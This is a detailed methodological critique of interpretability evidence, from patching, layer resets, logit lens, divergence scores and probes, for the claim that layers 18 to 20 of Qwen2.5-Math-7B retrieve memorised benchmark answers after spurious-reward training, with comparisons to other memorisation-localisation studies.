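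Patching between models needs no noise, but it creates a hybrid that nobody trained. *Represented but misread* (2026), which reports patches between base models and their SFT versions at 12 layers, concludes that hybrids "produce effects of their own". On the study's measure, OLMo 2's base model scored −0.12 and its SFT model −0.50. When the base model received the SFT model's states at the positions after the text under study, it scored −0.50 at layer 12 and −0.59 at layer 14. The patches recovered 1.0 and 1.24 times the difference between the two models, so the second overshot the SFT model's score. In another case, a patch took the base model to −0.48, although the SFT model scored only −0.04.

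A layer can also look unimportant because the experimenter patched it at the wrong token position. In the same OLMo 2 experiment, patching the states at the positions of the text itself did not transfer the difference at any layer. Loos and Eberle found that a few positions accounted for most of the effect, especially the last token of the prompt and the fixed tokens of the chat template.

The shape of the recovery curve over layers also depends on what the experimenter copies. Copying the whole residual stream after a layer, at every position, replaces everything computed up to that point. Near the top of the network, this leaves the base model little to compute, so recovery should approach 1. Copying one layer's MLP output replaces only one of the terms summed to form the residual stream, so recovery can rise and fall from layer to layer. A fall doesn't mean that the information has left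 the stream.

Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once because single layers have small effects. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers separately and adding up the effects. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect from joint patching was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. The layers in a window may jointly do something that none can do alone. Patching them together may also block uncorrected signals that would otherwise pass between them. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and attributing a window's effect to the window as a whole.

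The choice of metric can hide an effect or change where it appears. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the right answer with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Under subject swapping, the last token of the subject looked 4.33 times as important as the middle ones when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as important when measured by logit difference. Using probability can also hide components that work against an answer. In the names task, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 before patching, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Two heads were known to hurt performance, and both were detectable with the logit difference but only one with probability.

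Accuracy is even coarser. If a patch raises the probability of a memorised 4 from 0.1 to 0.4 but a wrong 3 is still more likely, a model that always picks the most likely token will still answer 3. But accuracy measures the benchmark score, which is what an auditor cares about, and it takes into account the solution the model writes before its answer. An auditor could report both accuracy and the logit difference between the correct answer and the base model's usual wrong one.

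Patches can also break the model. To rule this out, *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, counts a patch as flipping the answer between two options only if the options still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. For mathematics, a comparable check would be whether the patched model still writes coherent solutions and solves questions that both models normally get right.

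Patching can go in either direction. Copying from the tuned model to the base model tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the tuned behaviour, and copying from base to tuned tests whether the tuned model relies on it. Loos and Eberle ran both tests on 12 behaviours that they had trained into three models with LoRA. The tuned model's stored vectors were usually enough to make the base model answer in German, and the tuned model mostly stopped doing so without them. For skills such as converting Georgian spelling to sounds, the vectors were mostly neither sufficient nor needed. One form of misbehaviour in Qwen models needed both the tuned vectors and the tuned weights, at least when the patch left out the last prompt token. Each rate is based on 860 to 3,000 completions, so small differences are more reliable than they would be in a test with 50 answers.

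### Patching the tuned Qwen model into its base

Yan and colleagues took activations from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after spurious training, patched them into the base model, and measured how far accuracy recovered. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Patching MLPs recovered significantly more accuracy than patching attention heads. With MLP patches, recovery stayed high across the middle layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama and OLMo 2 showed no comparable recovery. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20, which they call the Functional Anchor, trigger the retrieval of memorised answers.

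Yan and colleagues call their method "path patching", but they describe ordinary activation patching. Path patching usually means a finer method that follows an effect along chosen connections between components. They also give two different descriptions of what they swap. In their account of the methods, they swap activations between leaked questions and stable ones, and look for layers that restore the memorised output in the stable context. In their account of the experiment, they replace the base model's activations with the tuned model's. Swapping between questions also transfers whatever differs between the questions, including their subject, length and answer, while swapping between models on one question transfers only differences between the models. The results fit the second description, which their appendix repeats for the control models.

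They also report "accuracy recovery" without giving a formula, so the plateau can be read in two ways. If the recovery curve shows plain accuracy on questions like the leaked MATH-500 ones, a patch that does nothing would score about 78%, the base model's accuracy on those questions, and a run of layers where patching had no effect would look like a high plateau. The only visible effect would then be the drop at layer 21, where the patch would have made the model less accurate. If the curve shows recovery as defined above, a high value means that the patch moved the base model toward the tuned one.

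Even on that more favourable reading, a plateau followed by a drop marks only a boundary between layers 20 and 21. Showing that the important band begins at layer 18 would require lower recovery at layers 15 to 17, but Yan and colleagues report no rise at layer 18. They choose layers 18 to 20, the last three of the plateau, because the effective signal is "fully present" there just before the decline. But if a patch at layer 14 recovers as much as one at layer 19, the patching experiment gives no reason to prefer layer 19.

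The drop has more than one possible explanation. The tuned model may have finished retrieving the answer by layer 20, so layer 21 adds little. Alternatively, the tuned model's layer 21 may produce output in a form that the base model's later layers can't use. Yan and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation when they attribute the drop to a divergence in feature space. If they are right, the two models differ at layer 21, but the difference may not be related to memorisation.

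A separate experiment on the same base model suggests that a broad plateau may be normal. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning with correct rewards to train a single vector that is added to the residual stream at one layer. They repeated this for each layer and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, including MATH-500. For most layers, the vector raised accuracy above that of the original model, and for many it recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning.

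The vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap. No layer comes after it, so it could not have started a retrieval process deeper in the network. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its solution with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt, the unmodified base model gained 10 to 11 points. A patch from the tuned model might also raise accuracy by changing how the base model starts its solution, and patches at many middle layers could probably do that.

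The vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than their neighbours, which Sinii and colleagues traced to the normalisation step at the input of layer 25. So a dip in a curve over layers can come from how the network rescales its activations. When they compared the vectors' average effects on the network's final state, layers 0 to 17 formed one cluster and layers 18 to 26 another, which hints at a boundary near layer 18. But these vectors came from training with correct rewards, so the boundary may be a general feature of the network instead of a place where it recalls answers.

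The comparison with Llama and OLMo 2 is of limited use as a control because spurious training barely improved these models. A patch had almost no gain to recover, whether or not memorisation causes such gains. A better control would be a model that improved greatly on questions it could not have memorised, such as the one from Mao and colleagues' best run with Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic word problems. If patching that model gave the same plateau and drop, the pattern would not be specific to memorised answers.

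The advantage of MLPs over attention heads fits the view that MLPs store facts, but it doesn't establish where the answer is stored. The tuned model's MLP at layer 19 receives a residual stream that the tuned layers below it have already changed, so its output can reflect those earlier changes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, make this objection to activation patching in general. They propose copying a component's weights instead of its activations, so that the component processes the target model's own inputs. When they applied both methods to a model trained to follow instructions, the most likely sources of the behaviour were in shallow layers, while middle layers gathered and routed the signal. Memorised answers may work differently, but the result shows how a middle layer can look like the source of a behaviour that began in earlier layers.

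### Resetting the tuned weights

Yan and colleagues also reset the MLP weights of a few layers in the tuned model to their base-model values. If the tuned model depends on the changes that training made in those layers, resetting them should lower its accuracy. They reset either layers 18 to 20 or layers 21 and 22, the first two of their Adapter layers, and tested the model on wrong-to-right questions, which they treat as leaked.

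| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 78% | 50% |
| Tuned | 98% | 88% |
| Tuned, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Tuned, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

On MATH-500, resetting layers 18 to 20 removes 12 of the 20 points gained in training, or 60%. On MinervaMath it removes 16 of 38 points, or 42%. Resetting layers 21 and 22 removes 30% and 26% of the gains. Accuracy on stable questions stays close to that of the tuned model after every reset.

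Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 matter more than layers 21 and 22, but they reset three layers in the first group and only two in the second. The MATH-500 loss per layer is 4 points for layers 18 to 20 and 3 points for layers 21 and 22, and the MinervaMath losses are 5.3 and 5 points, respectively. Most of the apparent difference comes from the number of layers reset.

The number of questions is probably small too. Yan and colleagues don't state it for these tests, but every percentage they report for the 7B model is even, as it would be with 50 questions per condition. MATH-500 has 128 wrong-to-right questions in total, so those 50 would be a sample. With 50 questions, resetting layers 18 to 20 would reduce the number of correct answers by a net six on MATH-500 and eight on MinervaMath, and the two resets would differ by three answers on each benchmark.

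An exact McNemar test ignores questions whose result stays the same and checks whether the rest changed in one direction more often than chance would predict. If the reset turned six right MATH-500 answers wrong and no wrong answer right, p is 0.03. With seven losses and one gain, p is 0.07. For MinervaMath, eight losses and no gains would give 0.008. The reset of layers 18 to 20 therefore probably has a real effect, especially as scores fell on both benchmarks. But a net difference of three answers between the resets can't give a p-value below 0.25 on either benchmark.

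A larger gap in the evidence is that Yan and colleagues report no resets of other windows of three consecutive layers. The model has 26 such windows, and resetting each one requires no training. If layers 18 to 20 are special, resetting them should remove more of the gain than resetting almost any other window. Without that comparison, their reset shows only that some of the gain depends on changes in those layers, which is probably true of at least some other windows too.

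Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, ran controls of this kind for a different purpose. They wanted to remove some mathematical ability from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after RLVR without harming the rest. They ranked its 112 attention weight matrices by how training had changed them, and updated only the top 96. Correct answers in the target categories fell from 45 to 37 out of 150, with eight lost and none regained. Updating the bottom 64 instead reduced the number only to 44. When they updated 96 matrices chosen at random, with a similar amount of forgetting, the model answered 182 to 186 of 256 GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 190 for the ranked set.

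A set of 96 out of 112 matrices is not a precise location, but the comparisons show that the matrices' ranking mattered as well as their number. Yan and colleagues' choice of layers 18 to 20 needs the same kind of test.

Stable questions are only a partial substitute for it because they are probably easier, and a damaged model can still answer easy questions while failing harder ones. A fairer control would use stable questions that the base model solves about as often as the leaked ones.

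Resetting layers also can't fully show where memorised answers are stored. The base weights may already contain the answers, and restoring those weights removes only what later training added. Resetting all 28 layers would return the base model. Yan and colleagues describe layers 18 to 20 as the primary storage for memorised knowledge, but the reset test shows which layers make the tuned model more successful than the base model, and the answers could be stored elsewhere.

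### Keeping only a few tuned layers

To test sufficiency, Yan and colleagues did the reverse. They kept the tuned weights in a few layers and reset all the others. On MinervaMath, where the base model scores 50% and the tuned model 88%, the results were:

| Tuned layers kept | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 42% | −0.21 |
| 21–22 | 32% | −0.47 |
| 18–22 | 46% | −0.11 |

All three recovery values, calculated with the formula above, are negative, which means each partly tuned model did worse than the base model. On MATH-500, keeping only layers 21 and 22 gave 80%, two points above the base model, a difference of one question out of 50.

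Yan and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the two groups of layers form a collaborative circuit, since keeping both works better than keeping either alone. But the difference between 42% and 46% is about two questions, and keeping both groups recovers none of the gain. If layers 18 to 22 contained the whole change that made the model retrieve its answers, this model should have scored well above 50%.

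These layers may still contribute to the gain despite the failure. During training, layers 18 to 22 adapted to the tuned layers below and above them. In the keep-only models, they receive the base model's activations and pass their outputs to its later layers, and this mismatch may itself hurt performance. The reset and keep-only results are compatible if the gain depends on many layers at once. The changes in layers 18 to 20 would then contribute to the gain but not be enough to produce it alone.

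Yan and colleagues also randomised layers 18 to 20 in the tuned model, and accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell to 34%. They take this as a sign that the layers are critical for triggering retrieval. But the result is 44 points below the base model, so randomising the layers did much more than undo the effect of spurious training. Random weights add noise to the residual stream, so every later layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and Nanda raise a milder form of this problem for noised prompts. To link the drop in accuracy to memory, one would have to show that randomising other layers in the same way harms accuracy on leaked questions less, or that the model with layers 18 to 20 randomised can still answer stable questions of equal difficulty.

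### The clean benchmark and a smaller model

Yan and colleagues report that accuracy on LiveMathBench, their clean benchmark, stayed at 70% in all the layer tests, and they conclude that layers 18 to 20 hold knowledge from contaminated data instead of general reasoning. However, the tuned model answers only 21 of LiveMathBench's 100 questions correctly, and the wrong-to-right and stable groups must both come from roughly those questions. The 70% could therefore be 7 out of 10 or 14 out of 20, and a 12-point drop like the one on MATH-500 would be only one or two answers.

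Yan and colleagues report an opposite result in their appendix. On LiveMathBench, the stable questions were more sensitive to changes in these layers than the wrong-to-right ones. They attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions, not to memory. They may be right, but that would mean that changing these layers can affect answers the model probably worked out, and that two groups can differ in sensitivity without contamination. The difference on MATH-500 could also have arisen without contamination.

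The largest reset effect was in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which also has 28 layers. Yan and colleagues reused the division into layers 18 to 20 and 21 to 22 rather than choosing layers to suit the smaller model. On 38 leaked MATH-500 questions, resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 2.6% (from 15 correct answers to one). Keeping only layers 21 and 22 gave 0%. MLP patches again recovered more than attention patches, with an area under the recovery curve of 0.079 compared with 0.050 (p = 0.0007).

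A fall from 15 correct answers to one is too large to be chance, and it strengthens the case that the tuned model depends on its weights in layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues also report that the largest mean drop for MLPs in this model was at layer 18, which is some evidence for the location. Whether the fall reflects lost memorisation depends on the base model's score on the same 38 questions, which they don't report. If the base model also answers about one correctly, the reset removed the gain from training, but if it answers ten, the reset damaged the model. The tuned model's score of 39.5% before the reset also casts doubt on the labels, since these are supposed to be questions it gets right.

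Yan and colleagues present the results from the smaller model as evidence within one model family and do not claim that the mechanism is universal. They did not find the same patching plateau in Qwen3-8B, a later model in the wider Qwen family.

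## Reading when the answer appears: logit lens, divergence and layer trajectories

Patching shows whether swapping part of a layer changes the answer, but it doesn't show what the layer's state contained. Yan and colleagues also read the states directly with a logit lens, a divergence score, a model of how the state changes from layer to layer, and a linear probe. All four methods point to layers between 18 and 23. Yan and colleagues take this as confirmation that the Anchor layers (18 to 20) trigger retrieval and that what they call the Adapter layers (21 onward) reshape the signal.

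### Predictions from the middle of the network

A transformer normally converts its residual stream into token scores only after the last layer. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied this final step to the middle layers of GPT-2 as well and called the method the logit lens:

q_ℓ = softmax(Norm(x_ℓ) · W_U)

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its output matrix. Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result, q_ℓ, is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers.

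In an invented example, the stream has just two numbers, the scores for "4" and "3", and there is no normalisation:

| After layer | Residual stream | Probability of "4" | Probability of "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 19 | (1.4, 0.4) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 21 | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 23 | (3.0, 1.0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 27 | (3.2, 1.0) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The answer "4" gains ground at layer 19, loses most of it by layer 21 and returns at layer 23.

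The logit lens works only if a model's middle layers represent tokens in roughly the same coordinates as its last layer. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, but the lens would then produce nonsense. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that some models come close to this failure. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In two other models, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

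The lens is also systematically biased towards some tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average reading differed from the average final output by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems with the tuned lens, which adds a learned translation for each layer:

TunedLens(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

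Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. A translation trained on a base model also works well on its fine-tuned versions. An auditor could therefore train one set of translations on the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B and use it to read the model before and after spurious training.

The choice of lens can change the layer at which an answer seems to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small model gets from "best" to its opposite, "worst". The process shows up only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but six layers earlier with the tuned lens.

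A readable early prediction may be only a guess. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with 33% of final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. On multiple-choice questions, the models first moved the valid options to the top, then chose between them in later layers. Many competition problems have a small whole number as their answer, so a "4" in a middle layer may mean only that the model is predicting some small number.

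A newer method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the later layers with their average linear effect on the output. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that it reveals readable content at depths where the logit lens reveals none, though roughly the first third of the layers remains mostly uninterpretable. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. On GPT-2 small, however, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. No lens is best for every model, so a claim about one layer is safer if two lenses give the same result.

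### One question answered two ways

Yan and colleagues applied the logit lens to two of the tuned model's solutions to the MATH-500 inequality question, one that reached the correct answer, 4, and one that answered 3. In the successful run, the MLP at layer 19 gave an early signal for "4". The probability of "4" dipped at layers 21 and 22, then the MLP at layer 23 raised it strongly. In the failed run, the signal at layer 19 was weaker, and the model answered 3 even though the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still pushed toward "4". They conclude that the later MLPs store the memorised answer and that the strength of the earlier signal determines whether the model retrieves it.

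This contrast between success and failure is based on one question. Two more Qwen2.5-Math questions show the same rise, dip and rise, but only in runs with correct answers. One asks for x in 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the other for the largest remainder after division by three. Both are easy enough for the model to solve without recall. There is also one question for Qwen3-8B.

The two solutions to the inequality question differ from the first words onward. Sampling introduces randomness only when the model picks a token, so two runs with identical text have identical activations at every layer. The weaker signal at layer 19 must therefore come from differences in the text the model had already written. That text contains the algebra slip and leads to 3, so we would expect a weaker signal for "4" even without any memorised answer.

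The later push toward "4" also has an ordinary explanation. In the failed solution, the model computes −1 + 4 because of the slip, so "4" is one of the numbers it has to add. In the successful solution, the model writes "−1 + 5 = 4" before it states its final answer, and it could copy the 4 from there.

A better test would use the altered question from earlier, in which 18 replaces 8 and the correct answer is 9. If the signal at layer 19 comes from memory, "4" should still rise there, and by more than in a model that was not trained on the original question.

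In LLaMA and OLMo, the answer emerged only in the last few layers, whether it was right or wrong. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that the models lack a retrieval mechanism, but late emergence is compatible with retrieval. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", which it could copy from the prompt. The logit lens still showed the word only in the very last layers.

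### Two uses of Jensen-Shannon divergence

A lens gives a whole probability distribution at each layer, and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) reduces the comparison of two such distributions to one number. For distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q),

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P · log₂(P/M) over all tokens. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common.

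In the invented example, layer 10 gives (0.5, 0.5) and the final output is (0.9, 0.1), so M is (0.7, 0.3). The two KL terms, 0.126 and 0.168, average 0.147 bits. The same calculation gives 0.035 bits at layer 19 and 0.118 at layer 21, because the prediction moves toward the final output and then away again.

That is the first use Yan and colleagues describe: a high score at a layer means that later layers still change the prediction substantially. Their main results come from a different calculation, in which they damage one MLP weight matrix and measure how far the model's output shifts. Qwen's MLP has three such matrices:

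MLP(x) = (σ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a smooth function that is zero at zero. The bracketed part gives the neuron activations kᵢ, and the rows of W_down are the value vectors wᵢ. The researchers replaced every entry of W_up with the matrix's mean, did the same for W_gate, and replaced W_down with random noise of the same overall size.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores for W_up and W_gate rose steadily to a peak at layers 21 and 22 and then fell, while the score for W_down rose and levelled off at a high value. In LLaMA and OLMo, all three scores rose steadily through the network. Yan and colleagues describe the Qwen peak as the place of "maximal parametric change", where training encoded the memorised content and altered how the model represents it.

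The test can't show this, because it doesn't compare the weights before and after training. It shows how much the tuned model's output depends on each layer's MLP for any purpose. Neural network weights usually average close to zero, so setting W_up or W_gate to its mean probably almost switches off the whole block. That would also explain why the two curves look alike. The original Qwen model may have the same peak, in which case spurious training did not create it. Running the test on that model would show whether it does.

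Studies that compare weights directly give little reason to expect the changes to be concentrated in two layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that RLVR makes most of its changes in the intermediate layers, with similar magnitudes at all depths. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) finds changes spread almost evenly over the network, with 60% to 90% of the weights in each layer unchanged. These results come from other models trained with other rewards, so Qwen trained with spurious rewards could differ. Subtracting the base weights from the tuned ones would show whether it does.

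### Modelling the path from layer to layer

The remaining tools compare groups of questions. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream:

x_ℓ₊₁ = x_ℓ + F(x_ℓ)

This has the same form as one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation, dx/dt = F(x), with depth in the role of time. Yan and colleagues therefore treat the states as points on a continuous path. They train a small two-layer network to predict the updates, then use it to compare the questions they label as leaked with the stable ones:

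separation force = ‖dh_leak/dt − dh_stable/dt‖

velocity difference = | ‖dh_leak/dt‖ − ‖dh_stable/dt‖ |

Here h is the modelled state, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If the average update at some layer is (3, 0) for leaked questions and (0, 3) for stable ones, the separation force is about 4.2, but the velocity difference is 0 because the two updates have the same length. If the updates are (6, 0) and (3, 0), both measures are 3.

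The separation force peaked at layers 18 to 20. The velocity difference was smallest at layer 19 and grew in later layers. Yan and colleagues say this "mathematically confirms" that layers 18 to 20 steer leaked questions onto a separate path, which later layers amplify.

The differential equation adds little evidence. The small network is fitted to the measured updates, so a good fit gives roughly the same result as averaging the updates in each group and subtracting one average from the other. If the fit is poor, the network's peak may be an artefact. Either way, the equation describes how two sets of activations differ but does not explain why.

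Any two groups of questions also have somewhat different averages, and the difference tends to be larger at layers that make large or variable updates. To check for this, an experimenter could shuffle the leaked and stable labels many times and recalculate the force at every layer. If the shuffled groups also peak at layers 18 to 20, the peak is evidence about those layers but not about leaked questions. Belrose and colleagues' work suggests also checking whether a few dimensions with very high variance, which hidden states often contain, account for most of the raw vector length, as they can.

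### A probe for leaked questions

Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell leaked questions from stable ones. Each probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. AUROC peaked at layer 20, which they interpret as the point where the Anchor layers have just finished injecting their signal.

This model's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and MATH-500 has only 500 questions. A linear probe can almost always separate that few points perfectly, even with random labels, so only its AUROC on held-out questions is informative. With so few questions, the best layer could also change from one split of the data to another.

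Difficulty is a plausible alternative explanation to memory, since the stable questions are probably easier. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard competition problems are for people. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty reached 0.838. The best probes generally used middle layers. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with GRPO, the difficulty probe's performance held steady or improved, particularly in the middle layers. Moving that model's activations toward "easy" raised its MATH-500 accuracy and made it write more Python, much as spurious rewards do.

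A probe can perform best in the middle of the network without any contamination. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025, *No Answer Needed*) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly. AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the midpoint, and the best layer was usually between the midpoint and the end. Layer 20 of 28 is in that range. This shows that a similar curve could have other causes, but the trivia probes did not transfer to GSM8K, so the same signal may not be what separates Yan and colleagues' mathematics questions.

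On trivia, a classifier that used only an embedding of the question's text did slightly better than the probe. An auditor should therefore also train a text-only classifier to separate the leaked questions from the stable ones. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success isn't evidence of an internal retrieval signal.

### Whether the tools confirm each other

The tools pick out neighbouring layers, and each gives information that patching does not:

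| Tool | Layers it picks out | What it adds to patching |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Rise at 19, dip at 21–22, rise at 23 | Which token gains or loses probability, and where |
| JSD after damaging an MLP matrix | Peak at 21–22 | How much the output depends on each part of an MLP |
| Separation force | Peak at 18–20 | Where the two groups' updates differ most |
| Linear probe | Peak at 20 | A score for each question |

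The agreement between the separation force and the probe is not strong evidence, because the two can't fail independently. Both use the same two groups of questions and the same residual streams, so a mistake in the labels would affect both results. The force measures how much each layer changes the difference between the groups, and the probe uses the difference that has built up so far. If layers 18 to 20 change it most, a probe should do well right after layer 20, whether the groups differ in memory, difficulty or subject.

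Yan and colleagues' account is also flexible enough to fit most late peaks. They assign a role to every layer from 18 to 27, over a third of the network. They treat the rise at layer 19 as a trigger, the dip at layers 21 and 22 as a transformation and the rise at layer 23 as an injection. A different sequence in the same range could have fitted the same two labels.

None of the tools alone shows that a layer causes the model to retrieve a memorised answer. The lens, the force and the probe only describe activations, and damaging an MLP matrix would shift the output no matter what the model uses that matrix for.

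Readings are more persuasive when they predict the result of an intervention. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to estimate the layer at which a model stops collecting valid answer options and starts choosing among them. They then copied activations from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice task, one layer at a time. Pythia-6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D when the copied layer came before the estimated one, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came after.

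The equivalent for Qwen would be to treat the layer-19 signal for "4" as a prediction to test. An experimenter would give the base and tuned models the same question and partial solution, find a point where only the tuned model favours "4", and copy the tuned model's layer-19 MLP output into the base model. If that layer triggers retrieval, the patch should raise "4" at layer 23 and in the final output by more than the same patch at layers 15 to 17.

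## Whether the same location appears in other models and other memorised text

Yan and colleagues found effects at layers 18 to 20 in two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, both with 28 layers. When they ran several of the same tests on Qwen3-8B, a later general-purpose model with 36 layers, the results only partly matched.

### The mixed result in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B also seems to be contaminated. When Yan and colleagues showed it more of each benchmark question, it completed more of the text and gave more correct answers. Its accuracy rose substantially after training with incorrect rewards.

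| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Output shift after damaging W_up or W_gate (JSD) | Peak at layers 21–22, then a fall | Peak at layer 33, then a fall |
| Logit lens, correct run | Rise, dip, rise | Rise, dip, rise |
| Logit lens, wrong run | Weaker early signal | Weaker early signal, several peaks |
| Patching tuned activations into the base model | High up to layer 20, drop at 21 | No middle-layer peak, much like Llama and OLMo 2 |

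The two JSD peaks are at different relative depths. Layers 21 and 22 are about 80% of the way through Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which would correspond to layer 28 in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B peak is at layer 33, which is 94% of the way through and has two layers after it.

Yan and colleagues attribute the missing patching peak to weaker contamination. In the truncation test, spurious training changed Qwen3-8B's completions less than it changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, especially on wrong-to-right questions. If training strengthened recall less, a patch would have less recall to transfer.

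However, they also take the JSD peak and the logit-lens pattern as signs that the retrieval mechanism is a systematic property of Qwen models on contaminated data. The two interpretations are hard to combine. Qwen3-8B improved a lot, so patching had a gain to recover, unlike in Llama or OLMo 2. If recall through a few middle layers produced that gain, patching those layers should have recovered some of it. If recall produced little of the gain, something else raised Qwen3-8B's score and may have helped raise Qwen2.5-Math's too.

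Qwen3-8B may instead retrieve answers by a different mechanism, such as one spread over so many layers that no single patch is enough. Or the tests may not be detecting retrieval, since the JSD test responds to any use of an MLP and the logit-lens result comes from one question.

It would help to patch only the questions that Qwen3-8B can complete word for word. If weak contamination is the explanation, middle-layer patches should recover more on these questions than on the rest.

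### Where other studies locate verbatim recall

Most research on locating memorised text concerns verbatim recall, in which a model sees the start of a training passage and reproduces the next 32 or 50 tokens exactly. In an early study, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model, had memorised. They computed gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on a passage. Memorised paragraphs had more of their gradient in the lower layers than other text did, and one attention head in layer 1 stood out. This head attends mainly to rare tokens, which could help the model identify a passage.

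Stoehr and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget the memorised paragraphs more completely than fine-tuning every weight did. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. But they also describe memorisation as spread over many layers, and their patching experiments identified different components than the gradients did.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found no such compact location. They trained two copies of a Pythia model on almost identical data, with a set of new passages inserted for only one copy. They patched activations from the copy trained on those passages into the other, the control, much as Yan and colleagues later patched a tuned model into its base. In a model with 160 million parameters, patching the residual stream after the last layer made the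 control produce the next memorised token 85% of the time. Patches almost never made it produce four memorised tokens in a row. Without any patch, the control already predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly.

Huang and colleagues then gave each MLP and attention block in the control the input that the corresponding block received in the copy that had seen the passages, keeping the control's own weights. In most layers, the control's block reproduced more than half of the other block's effect. A few blocks in layers 1, 3 and 4 reproduced only around 30%, so these low layers are the most likely places for passage-specific storage. They conclude that a model reconstructs much of a memorised passage with its general language ability, prompted by internal states distributed over many tokens.

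Huang and colleagues also tested how well unlearning methods work, including the sparse fine-tuning used by Stoehr and colleagues. Models treated with gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning still reproduced 22% of the passages in full when given the original prompts, and 56% when the researchers shifted the start of the prompt or replaced words with similar ones. Changing the located weights had stopped some prompts from producing the text but had not removed it from the model.

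Part of the disagreement over location may arise because some "memorised" text is easy to guess. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) distinguished between passages the model has to recall and those whose continuation largely follows from the prompt, such as repeated phrases. They trained small neural networks to classify text as guessed, recalled or non-memorised, using the attention weights of three Pythia models. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 89.0% for every class. With an older four-way classification, the lowest score for any class was 64.7%.

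Dentan and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, the attention patterns that identified guessed text were strongest at layer 6, and those for recalled text were strongest at the last layer. They also found that 54% of the samples in the dataset from Stoehr and colleagues were code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to predict. The head in layer 1 may therefore have more to do with guessing than with recall. But Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention and did not change any component to see whether recall stopped.

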